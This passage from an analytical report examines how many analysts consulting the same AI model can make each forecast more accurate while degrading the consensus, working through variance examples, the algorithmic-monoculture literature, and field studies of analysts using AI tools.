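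The models' written reasoning was usually sound. When told to differ from a copy of themselves, they looked for an obscure answer, but a copy that reasons the same way often finds the same one. Two players who cannot communicate or tell themselves apart can reliably avoid giving the same answer only by choosing at random. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would match its copy every time, however good its reasoning.

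Ballestero and colleagues found that two copies of a model agreed only 12% of the time when each was told to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but people were still better at giving different answers. People also did better than models that were each given the age, job and education of a real participant. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

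Suppose ten analysts distrust the $2.00 consensus for the retailer, and each asks the same model for a contrarian forecast. The model may give most of them the same objection, perhaps that inventory is building up, and a figure near $1.85. Those analysts would then share a new forecast that each might think was original. The fall from 27% to 8% suggests that using different models should help more than rewording the request.

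Random choice works for naming cities, but it would not help the analysts because forecasts can be compared with outcomes. Telling a model to disagree regardless of the evidence therefore amounts to telling it to anti-herd. Asking it what evidence would make the consensus wrong is a different request, which this experiment did not test.

### Why the results differ

The models in Hansen and Lee's experiment ignored other traders, while most of those in Hu and Zhao's could be swayed by a single invented sentence. The two experiments had no models in common, which may explain part of the difference, but the form of the opinion probably explains more. A model can adopt a rating without further reasoning because it is already in the terms the prompt asks for. To draw a conclusion from a list of trades, the model must first work out what each trader must have known. When Hansen and Lee put that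 conclusion into words, three of their four models followed it in most of the cases where it applied. The false comments that misled traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated market also spelled out what to do.

If this explanation is right, an analyst who pastes a broker's note into a prompt should expect the price target to influence the model more than the figures behind it. Deleting the rating would not remove the influence entirely, because the rest of the note is written to support the rating.

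Whether a model follows the opinions it is shown also depends on the task. The trading game gave the reliability of the private signal, so a model could calculate its own answer and compare it with the price. A report on a company is seldom enough to determine whether its shares will do well, so the model's view is weak and easy to change. Most forecasting questions fall somewhere between these two cases.

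Some of the opinions also deserved to be followed more than others. The human median and the market prices were good evidence, and the models that used them gained accuracy or could have gained more by following them more closely. Analysts' ratings barely predicted later returns, and the invented ratings had no predictive value, but models followed both. This suggests that models do not judge the reliability of opinions well. The evidence is not conclusive, because Hu and Zhao's prompts included no information about the analysts' records, and a reader who knows nothing about an analyst may reasonably assume some competence.

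To test directly whether a model learns from an opinion or just follows it, researchers could show it the same opinion with different track records, such as a consensus that has typically missed by 3, 10 or 30 cents. They could measure the model's own typical miss and how its errors correlate with those of the consensus, calculate the best weight to give the consensus in each case, and compare that weight with how far the model moved. A model that moved equally far in all three cases would be following the opinion without regard to its value, while one whose moves matched the calculated weights would be learning from it. None of these studies ran this test.

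## How a model that helps each analyst can make the consensus worse

An analyst who gives a model's forecast the right weight becomes more accurate, but if nine colleagues do the same with the same model, the average of all ten forecasts can become less accurate. This can happen even if all ten judge the model correctly, publish their honest best estimates and never copy each other.

### Ten analysts and one model

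Suppose ten analysts make unbiased forecasts of a retailer's earnings. Their errors are independent, and each has a variance of 1, scaled to represent a typical miss of 10 cents a share. The error of their average forecast has a variance of 0.10, a typical miss of 3.2 cents. All ten can consult the same model, whose error is independent of theirs and has a variance of 0.5, a typical miss of 7.1 cents.

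Each analyst publishes a blend, with weight w on the model's figure and 1 − w on her own. The variance of her error is:

0.5w² + (1 − w)²

The best blend weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The model's precision is 1/0.5 = 2 and hers is 1, so the model gets two thirds of the weight. Blending cuts her variance to 0.5 × 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.33, a typical miss of 5.8 cents.

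All ten blends share the model's error, so averaging them shrinks only the analysts' own part. The variance of the consensus is:

0.5w² + (1 − w)²/10

With w at two thirds, this is 0.222 + 0.011 = 0.233. The consensus now typically misses by 4.8 cents, up from 3.2 cents before anyone had the model.

The best blend for the consensus also follows from precision. Ten independent analysts have a combined precision of 10 and the model has a precision of 2, so the model should get a weight of 2/12, or one sixth. The variance of the consensus is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

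| Weight on the model | Variance, one analyst | Variance, consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 1/6 | 0.71 | 0.083 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

Each analyst correctly sees that the model is twice as precise as she is. But the model's forecast is only one forecast, and the average includes it ten times.

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), a study of decision aids, describes group accuracy as depending on both individual accuracy and diversity. In the example, the average individual error falls by 0.67, from 1 to 0.33, but the expected spread falls by 0.80, from 0.90 to 0.10. The consensus error therefore rises by the difference, 0.13.

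Even without AI, the mean analyst forecast gives too much weight to what all analysts know and too little to what each knows privately, as Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) proved in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*. A model that every analyst consults adds to the information they share.

### When the shared model helps the consensus too

Let the model's variance be m and the number of analysts N. If every analyst uses the blend that is best for her, the variance of the consensus is m(N + m) / [N(1 + m)²]. This is lower than the unaided 1/N only if:

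m < 1/(N − 2)

| Analysts | Consensus without a model | With a model of variance 0.5 | With a model of variance 0.1 | With a model of variance 0.02 | Model helps if its variance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.226 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.036 |

The model in the example would help a group of three, make no difference to a group of four and harm any larger group. To improve the consensus of ten analysts, it would need a variance below 0.125, so it would have to be almost as accurate as the whole unaided group. A system as good as the best bots on Metaculus might be accurate enough, but a chatbot only as good as one analyst would not.

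Greater accuracy does not always reduce the harm. A very bad model does little damage because analysts ignore it. For a group of ten, the most damaging model has a variance of 1.25, slightly worse than a single analyst, and raises the variance of the consensus from 0.100 to 0.278. Even a model that helps may help much less than it could. A model with a variance of 0.1 lowers the consensus variance from 0.100 to 0.083, but the right weights would lower it to 0.050.

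Analysts could each consult a different model. If ten models each have a variance of 0.5, the consensus improves only when the correlation between the models' errors is below one third. At a correlation of 0.5, the rough estimate for the judgement errors of three older models, the variance of the consensus is 0.133, which is higher than without models.

The harm arises because the model's figure enters every forecast, so AI help that works as teaching may avoid it. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which one group had AI help with its first 15 cases and none with the next 15. On the unaided cases, individuals in this group were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% in a group that never had AI. Committees drawn from the AI-trained group were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for committees drawn from the other group. The committees improved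 along with the individuals because the people who had learned from the AI still made different mistakes.

### Two firms and one ranking

The best-known argument that a better shared tool can harm a group concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The candidates have a true order of quality, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

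Here is a small case, worked out with one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
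| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Whatever the rival does, a firm does better with the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and average 61.8, although they would have averaged 62.1 if neither had. If the algorithm wrongly puts the best candidate last, both firms pass him over. With two human evaluators, the second firm evaluates him separately and may hire him. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when neither does.

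Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than that list's second choice. Second, a firm must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver. The loss can occur without any unusual event, so firms might not notice it.

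The loss is usually small. It is about 4% in one of their cases, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and in some other cases a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than an independent one of equal accuracy. Ballestero and colleagues give an example with a larger loss, in which two firms' AI agents can screen either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. When the agents read different types of document, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% when they read the same type.

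Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) For any number of firms and sources of advice, under a mild condition on the rankings, the best possible total value is at most twice the total reached when each firm acts in its own interest.

### What carries over to forecasting

In both settings, each person sensibly adopts the better shared tool and ignores the effect on the group. Both losses also occur without a shock or a broken model.

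The settings differ in who bears the loss. Two firms cannot hire the same candidate, so one firm's choice of ranking changes which candidates are left for the other, and both end up worse off. Ten analysts can all publish $2.00 without interfering with each other. In the ten-analyst example, every analyst is more accurate than before, and a client who follows only one of them gets a better forecast, but readers who rely on the consensus get a worse one.

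The limit of two therefore does not apply here. Its proof relies on firms being free to switch to a source that is better for them, and an analyst who already uses her best blend has no better option. The analysts lose none of their own accuracy, but the loss measured by the variance of the consensus has no upper limit. With ten analysts and a model of variance 0.5, that variance is 2.8 times the lowest possible, and with 100 analysts it is about 23 times.

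### Why analysts would not correct this themselves

If one of the ten analysts gives the model only one sixth of the weight in her forecast to help the consensus, and the other nine change nothing, her typical miss rises from 5.8 cents to 8.4, while the consensus's falls from 4.8 cents to 4.6. An employer who scores her on her own accuracy would see only that her forecasts got worse.

A shared mistake also does each analyst little harm, because being wrong with everyone else is safer than being wrong alone, as in the reputational models of herding. Analysts may not know there is a problem. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found that consensus forecasts of economic growth in many countries gave too much weight to older public information. Individual forecasters were not irrational, and they seemed unaware of the effect. A simple adjustment cut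 the errors by 5%, so the everyday loss of accuracy was modest.

Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average put more weight on their private information than is best for accuracy, especially when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus. In the example, analysts would have to give their own work two thirds of the weight, twice the one third that is best for their own accuracy, to keep the model from harming the consensus. Da and Huang's regressions on Estimize imply that users who had not seen others' forecasts gave their private information about 1.7 times the efficient weight, and those who had seen them about 1.2 times. Both figures are below two, but these users were weighing their information against a consensus, not a model.

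Paying analysts for relative accuracy might not help either. Aharoni, Einhorn and Zeng (2017) analyse two analysts who compete on accuracy and find that the better-informed one may choose to understate her private information.

A good model also gives an analyst less reason to do her own research. If she does no research and publishes the model's figure, her error variance is m. Research lowers it to m/(1 + m). When m is 0.5, research reduces her typical miss from 7.1 cents to 5.8. When m is 0.1, the reduction is only from 3.2 cents to 3.0, which may not justify visiting the shops.

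If all ten analysts stop doing research, their consensus is the model's forecast. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a similar result for AI agents. A market of ten agents running on the same model was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies the same substitution in market prices. The more an investor's AI can infer from public records, the less a private clue changes the investor's forecast, and the less of that clue reaches the price through trading. In a numerical example, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls by about 16% once some investors have adopted advanced AI and everyone has retrained. But prices become more useful to people who cannot analyse the public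 record as thoroughly, so some readers gain while others lose, as with the consensus.

Shimao also tested language models directly on 50 cases, each a company in one quarter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol received the same financial data and a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model moved its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate. The difference is small and does not show whether either model gave the estimate the right weight.

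### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring paper. The most common objection to monoculture is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs, and that someone whom one firm narrowly rejects may be next on the list that the firms share. This dispute doesn't apply to forecasting, where nobody competes for a place.

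They take the loss of information more seriously but do not think it decisive. One of their replies is that decision-makers are never really independent, since people share biases and information. This is a serious challenge to the ten-analyst example. If the analysts' errors already correlate at 0.2, their unaided consensus has a variance of 0.28, and consulting the model lowers it to 0.25. The model helps whenever that correlation is above one sixth, and analysts' errors usually correlate by more than that.

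But this assumes the model does not share the analysts' common error. Much of that error comes from events nobody foresaw, and the model would miss those too. Suppose the analysts' common error accounts for 0.2 of the model's variance of 0.5. Each analyst's best blend then gives the model 73% of the weight, and the variance of the consensus rises from 0.28 to 0.36. Whether a shared model helps a real group therefore depends on whether it corrects the analysts' common mistakes or repeats them.

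Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a firm that finds new information can hire good people whom the others overlook. A trader can similarly profit from information that the price leaves out, but an analyst scored only on accuracy cannot, because her most accurate forecast is the blend that harms the consensus. A contest that rewards standing out would push her away from that blend.

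Their remaining reply is that one algorithm could combine everything that many separate ones know. In their simulated market with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates performed best. Separate rankings came close behind, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse than both. Similarly, if someone combined the ten analysts' unblended estimates with the model's and gave everyone the result, all ten would publish the same figure, with a variance of 0.083. Both the analysts and the readers of the consensus would be better off than under any other arrangement in the example.

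The unblended estimates are hard to get. Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Forecasting is an easier case. An analyst can write down a number before she opens the model, as Estimize's users did before they saw the consensus, though she still needs a reason to do the research behind it.

Hedden and Raghavan find one objection to monoculture most compelling, which is that it leads to too little exploration. In their simulations, people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. When everyone shares one record, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups are less likely to make that mistake together. Hedden and Raghavan think hiring partly avoids this problem because firms cannot all hire the same person, so they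 have to try others. Analysts, however, can all use the same model. If all ten rely on it and none visits the shops, nobody will find out whether visits would have improved the forecasts.

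## What happened to forecasts when analysts gained AI tools

In the ten-analyst example, a model made every analyst more accurate but their average less accurate. To find out whether this happens among real analysts, researchers would have to separately measure each analyst's accuracy, the spread of the forecasts, and the accuracy of the consensus. Most studies of people with AI tools measured only individual accuracy, often relative to colleagues, which does not change if every analyst adopts the same mistake.

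### A forecasting experiment with a chatbot

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. On 21 November 2023 they asked people recruited online to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean, and Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network). After exclusions, 991 people remained.

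Participants were randomly assigned one of three chatbots to consult. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The control group had an older and much weaker model that was told not to forecast. Because every group had AI, the experiment compares a capable assistant that discusses numbers with a weak one that does not, rather than with no assistant.

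Both capable assistants made individuals more accurate. The average error fell by 24% with the careful assistant and by 28% with the biased one, and skilled and unskilled forecasters gained about equally. The biased assistant's benefit is surprising because, when the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, it overestimated all six numbers, including the number of migrants by 471%. The Bitcoin question explains part of the benefit. Many people guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, and the biased assistant's inflated figures raised their forecasts. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced individual error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

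Schoenegger and colleagues also scored each group on its medians. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Individual error, without the Bitcoin question | Group score, all six questions | Group score, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, gave no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
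| Biased | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On the five remaining questions, the careful assistant improved both individual and group accuracy. The biased one also improved individual accuracy but nearly doubled the group's error. One would expect this if forecasts that had been scattered widely on both sides of the answer moved closer to it but ended up mostly on the same side. When all six questions are included, the group using the biased assistant scored best, because the assistant's tendency to guess high happened to help on the Bitcoin question. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that AI assistance did not consistently damage the wisdom of the crowd, and remain agnostic about its overall effect.

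Two things weaken the evidence that the biased assistant did harm. The researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question after seeing the results. Their description also leaves unclear whether the group score is the error of the median forecast, which measures the crowd's accuracy, or the median of individual errors, which measures a typical forecaster's.

They did not report how far apart the forecasts were, but they did report how much people's errors varied. On all six questions, errors varied less in both groups with a capable assistant than in the control group. This is consistent with forecasts moving closer together, but errors also vary less when they are smaller.

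The effect on the crowd depends on whether people copied the assistant's number or learned from the conversation, as people did in the cancer-diagnosis experiment. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the discussion itself accounted for much of the improvement, since the biased assistant helped almost as much as the careful one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that their experiment does not isolate the mechanism.

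The assistant is also three years old. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023, seven months before the experiment. A current assistant would forecast much better, which should make it less likely to harm a consensus. But people would also have more reason to adopt its figure unchanged.

### Analysts with FactSet's AI

Professional analysts provide a more realistic test, but researchers can rarely see which of them use AI. So Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, relied on the notes that analysts print under their charts and tables, such as "Source: FactSet". FactSet, which sells financial data to brokers, launched an assistant called Mercury on 14 December 2023, at no extra charge to existing subscribers. Mercury is built on language models, answers questions from FactSet's databases and draws charts.

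Xue and colleagues analysed reports by 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers from January 2022 to October 2024, a sample of 46,853 report-company pairs. They compared reports that cited FactSet with those that did not, before and after Mercury's launch, controlling for differences between analysts, companies and brokers. A FactSet citation does not show whether the analyst used Mercury, and some analysts in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% before the launch to nearly 50%.

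After the launch, the reports citing FactSet became richer than the others, with 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

The researchers calculated relative accuracy by subtracting the analyst's own miss from the median miss of all analysts who had forecast the company in the past 90 days, then dividing by the standard deviation of the misses. If that standard deviation is 6 cents a share for the retailer, a drop of 0.157 in relative accuracy means missing by about one cent more.

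Most of the loss in accuracy fell on busy analysts, meaning those who covered many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Other analysts lost little or nothing. Xue and colleagues argue that the new tool supplied more material than busy people could check and weigh. In line with this, the evidence in a typical FactSet report became more contradictory after the launch, and forecasts were less accurate when the evidence conflicted.

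Xue and colleagues tested this explanation with a conventional machine-learning program that forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' accounts and the recent consensus. The program was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average, and its forecasts did not get worse for FactSet reports after the launch. They infer that the information was still good and that human attention was the bottleneck. However, the program's inputs included the consensus, so it might have done well while making little use of what the reports added. They acknowledge that it was also trained partly on data from years after the ones it forecast.

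The effect on the consensus depends on whether overloaded analysts each misjudge the extra material in their own way or trust the same misleading chart. The attention explanation suggests separate misjudgements, in which case the consensus would have lost less accuracy than the individual analysts did, the reverse of the ten-analyst example. The paper's main tests cover neither dispersion nor consensus accuracy, and they do not show whether FactSet users now err together more often.

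### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, which let researchers see what happened when analysts lost access to it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. They issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted.

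An earlier version of the paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found the drop in output. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, Italian analysts became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast, and their forecast frequency fell by 29.0%. Mirova cautions that analysts may have evaded the ban, and that the ban could also have affected the companies they covered.

Forecast accuracy fell when analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, but it also fell after FactSet launched Mercury. These results seem to conflict. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mostly saved analysts time on routine work, whereas Mercury gave them more to read. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in country, period and tool, so it remains a guess.

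One finding by Bertomeu and colleagues bears on dispersion and the consensus, though neither was a main result. During the ban, analysts relied more on industry-wide information, so ChatGPT may have been helping them work out what was particular to each company. Analysts who rely on the same view of an industry tend to err in the same direction, so on this reading ChatGPT had made their errors less alike.

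The fall in output also affects the consensus, though probably not much by reducing the number of opinions. At an error correlation of 0.5, losing three of ten forecasters lowers the effective number of independent forecasters only from 1.82 to 1.75. The fall in output would do more harm if the remaining forecasts were out of date.

### Bolder forecasts and the limits of heavy use

In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found that analysts used the time AI saved them to gather information themselves. They studied investment banks' spending on AI and interviewed analysts. At banks that invested more, analysts forecast sooner after companies filed their annual reports, especially once regulators required the reports to be in a format that computers could read easily. The analysts also took part in more earnings calls and covered new companies and industries. Their forecasts were better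 and bolder, particularly where private information was important and obtainable. The study found similar results when Morgan Stanley launched its in-house assistant, AskResearchGPT.

If this finding holds, it is good for the consensus, because new private information makes errors less alike. It also goes against the prediction that a good model gives an analyst less reason to do her own research. But much of the banks' spending probably went on kinds of AI that predate chatbots and do not offer an opinion for the analyst to adopt. Banks that spend heavily on AI may also hire better analysts in the first place.

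Grennan and Michaely (2021) describe an earlier version of this shift, from before analysts had language models. Analysts covering companies that generated a lot of data were more likely to turn to soft skills, such as drawing on personal contacts, and the information they obtained this way helped improve consensus forecasts. But these analysts were also more likely to leave the profession, and a disproportionate share of those who left were highly accurate. Competition from outside AI systems also made the remaining research less novel. A study that follows only the analysts who stay can therefore find that AI helped them but miss what the consensus lost when others left.

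AI could also improve a consensus by removing a mistake that all analysts share. *AI-powered Analysts*, by Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu, found more accurate forecasts at brokers that had integrated AI more fully, partly because AI reduced analysts' optimism and the effects of fatigue. Averaging forecasts does not remove optimism that all analysts share, so a tool that makes them all less optimistic improves the consensus by as much as it improves each of them. The paper did not report the effect on the consensus. Its finding on fatigue is also hard to reconcile with FactSet's launch of its research assistant, Mercury, after which busy analysts did worst. Brokers that build AI into their whole routine may relieve analysts of work that a tool like Mercury adds.

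*Too Much of a Good Thing* reports that moderate use of AI made analysts more accurate, but that relying on it too heavily weakened the gain. The effect was stronger where analysts had little other information. Low-skilled analysts benefited, while high-skilled analysts showed no significant change. Schoenegger and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference by skill.

The ten-analyst example would produce a curve of this shape, but in that example the consensus is most accurate when analysts rely on the model much less than is best for their individual accuracy. The study measured individual accuracy, so the level of use classed as moderate could still be too high for the most accurate consensus.

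### A tilt that analysts pick up from models

Several analysts can make the same bold forecast because they consulted the same model, so a forecast's boldness does not show that it is independent. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) provides evidence of a shared opinion passing from models to analysts. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the standards by which some investors judge companies.

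Li and Yu first put questions from two published surveys of investors to ten language models. American retail investors had expected a diversified ESG portfolio to return 5.2% a year over ten years, against 7.1% for the US market. The models expected nearly equal returns, 6.6% for the ESG portfolio and 6.8% for the market. Their answers also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 points for the investors. Part of that difference is because Li and Yu ran the models on settings that keep answers nearly constant.

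They then used AI-detection software on more than 36,000 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024. Once analysts started using language models, they were more likely to give positive ratings to companies with high ESG scores and became more optimistic about those companies than the consensus was. They became slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores. A general increase in optimism would not produce this pattern. However, analysts who were already becoming more favorable toward high-scoring companies might have been quicker to adopt AI, and the models' assessments may turn out to be right. The main results cover the direction of analysts' opinions, not their accuracy or spread.

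A shared tilt like this could make dispersion misleading. Suppose ten analysts would all forecast $2.00 for a company, but a model leads its users to forecast $2.10.

| Analysts using the model | Consensus | Standard deviation of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | 0 cents |
| 1 | $2.01 | 3 cents |
| 5 | $2.05 | 5 cents |
| 10 | $2.10 | 0 cents |

Dispersion rises until half the analysts use the model and then falls back to zero, while the consensus moves steadily towards the model's figure. Early adopters look bold because most of their colleagues do not use the model yet. A study done halfway through could report more diverse opinions while more analysts were coming to rely on a single source.

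The effect of adoption on variety is easier to see in creative work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI assistance improved individual work and reduced effort, but that collective diversity declined as more people adopted it. Unlike similar creative ideas, which are a loss in themselves, similar forecasts are a loss only if they contain the same error.

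### Analysts who share a data provider

The best field evidence on the consensus concerns shared data and predates language models. Coleman and Dyer (2024), in *Financial Data Providers and the Diversity of Market Opinions*, collected 595,642 reports that about 3,600 analysts wrote between 2008 and 2017. They used the sources cited in the reports to infer which data providers each broker subscribed to, then compared pairs of analysts who forecast the same company's earnings for the same year.

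Analysts whose brokers had similar subscriptions made more similar forecasts. When the overlap between two brokers' providers increased by one standard deviation, the similarity of their analysts' forecasts rose by about 15%, and the chance that both forecasts were equally bold rose by 3%. The analysts also published closer together in time. The pattern held when a broker changed its subscriptions and when an analyst moved to a broker with different ones, so lasting similarities between certain brokers don't fully explain it.

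Data providers process company filings differently, so figures such as the adjusted earnings that investors watch can vary from one provider to another. If a provider counts the retailer's warehouse sale as ordinary profit, its subscribers can all start from the same wrong figure without any AI. Many practitioners told Coleman and Dyer that they expected no effect, since the providers take most of their figures from the same filings. The effect was strongest for paid data and weaker for public sources. It was also weaker among analysts ranked as All-Stars, who probably have better access to company managers.

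Coleman and Dyer also found that a consensus tended to be more accurate when its forecasts drew on more varied providers. They measured both dispersion and the accuracy of the consensus, which no study of analysts with language models has yet done. But their accuracy result is a correlation, and brokers with different subscriptions may also use different methods. Mixing methods improves a consensus on its own, as Drake and colleagues found when they sorted forecasts into types.

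The forecast horizon may matter too. At a May 2026 panel, published as the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the finance professor Thierry Foucault described work with Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard on US analysts. Over a long period, the analysts' short-term forecasts improved, but their forecasts for two or more years ahead got worse. The researchers link this to new kinds of data, which reveal a lot about next quarter's earnings but little about the distant future. Studies that measure accuracy only on the next annual result would miss such a decline. The Blue Chip consensus forecast of economic growth also deteriorated most at long horizons after economists began sharing computer models.

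Tools like Mercury combine a shared data provider with a shared model that reads the data. Nobody has separated the two effects.

### The Metaculus crowd after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the source of the 0.77 error correlation between three models, also tests whether the models have influenced human forecasters. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether the crowd had moved towards the forecasts the three models later gave.

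The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for the eventual outcomes, the crowd had closed about 2.3% of the gap between its old forecast and the models' forecast. If the crowd's forecast had been 40% and the models' 60%, this would be a move of about half a percentage point. The margin of error runs from a small move away from the models to closing 7.3% of the gap, so the models may or may not have influenced the crowd.

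If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, reaching the conventional 80% would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro says about 500 would be enough, but by the same formula that would raise the chance only to about 46%.

The study has another problem that a larger sample would not fix. Spiro measured whether forecasts moved towards those of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which nobody could consult in early 2023. Metaculus users then had a much weaker, two-month-old ChatGPT, and probably few of them used it for forecasting. The study could therefore hardly have found influence, and it is weak evidence about forecasters who now consult models that rival superforecasters. Spiro adds that Metaculus users are unusually skilled and that the platform's median would hide copying by a minority.

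The variance of the crowd's median forecasts across questions did not change either. The study did not measure dispersion in the sense used here, so it does not show whether people forecasting the same question moved closer together.

Spiro's remaining test checks whether the crowd increasingly overestimated the same kinds of events as the models, as it should have if people were absorbing the models' errors. Spiro sorted questions into economics, geopolitics, health, society and technology, and correlated the models' average bias in each category with the crowd's. The correlation was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT and −0.28 for later ones. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and that the greater danger is that they will confirm existing errors rather than introduce new ones.

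Each correlation is based on five points. After ChatGPT's launch, the health category had six questions and technology had eight. With so few questions, a category's average bias can easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance, and the crowd's bias on technology in that period was only −8 points. In Spiro's own test, the change in correlation was well within what chance could produce.

Like the 0.77, the high earlier correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets of errors depend on the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 earlier technology events happened, everyone who forecast them would appear to have overestimated technology. The models may well have inherited human biases, but a correlation over five categories is not enough to establish that.

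### What each study measured

No study of people with AI tools has reported all three outcomes. A dash in the table marks an outcome that is not among a study's main results.

| Study | Individual accuracy | Dispersion | Accuracy of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues, chatbot experiment | Better | — | Mixed |
| Xue and colleagues, FactSet | Worse relative to peers, mainly for busy analysts | — | — |
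| Bertomeu and colleagues, ChatGPT ban | Worse without the tool | — | — |
| Shanthikumar and Yoo, banks' AI spending | Better | Bolder forecasts | — |
| Kimbrough and colleagues, brokers' AI use | Better | — | — |
| *Too Much of a Good Thing* | Better with moderate use | — | — |
| Li and Yu, ESG | — | Users tilt towards the same companies | — |
| Coleman and Dyer, shared data before language models | — | Lower with shared providers | Better with varied providers |
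| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Metaculus | — | — | No detectable pull towards models' forecasts |

### What supervisors warn about

Financial supervisors began warning about monoculture before most of this evidence existed, but they have a different harm in mind. According to *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying*, a 2026 opinion article in Advisor Perspectives, the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements all say that markets could move together more, and stress could get worse, if many firms relied on the same AI models. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described a possible monoculture in which firms no longer have any financial incentive to use a different model.

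These warnings concern trading in a crisis, whereas the studies mostly cover earnings forecasts in ordinary times, and the two can differ. When Italy banned ChatGPT, bid–ask spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices) widened there, so the tool seems to have been helping the market from day to day. But that doesn't show what would happen if many firms' models misread the same shock, and none of the studies of analysts with language models covers a crisis on the scale of 2008.

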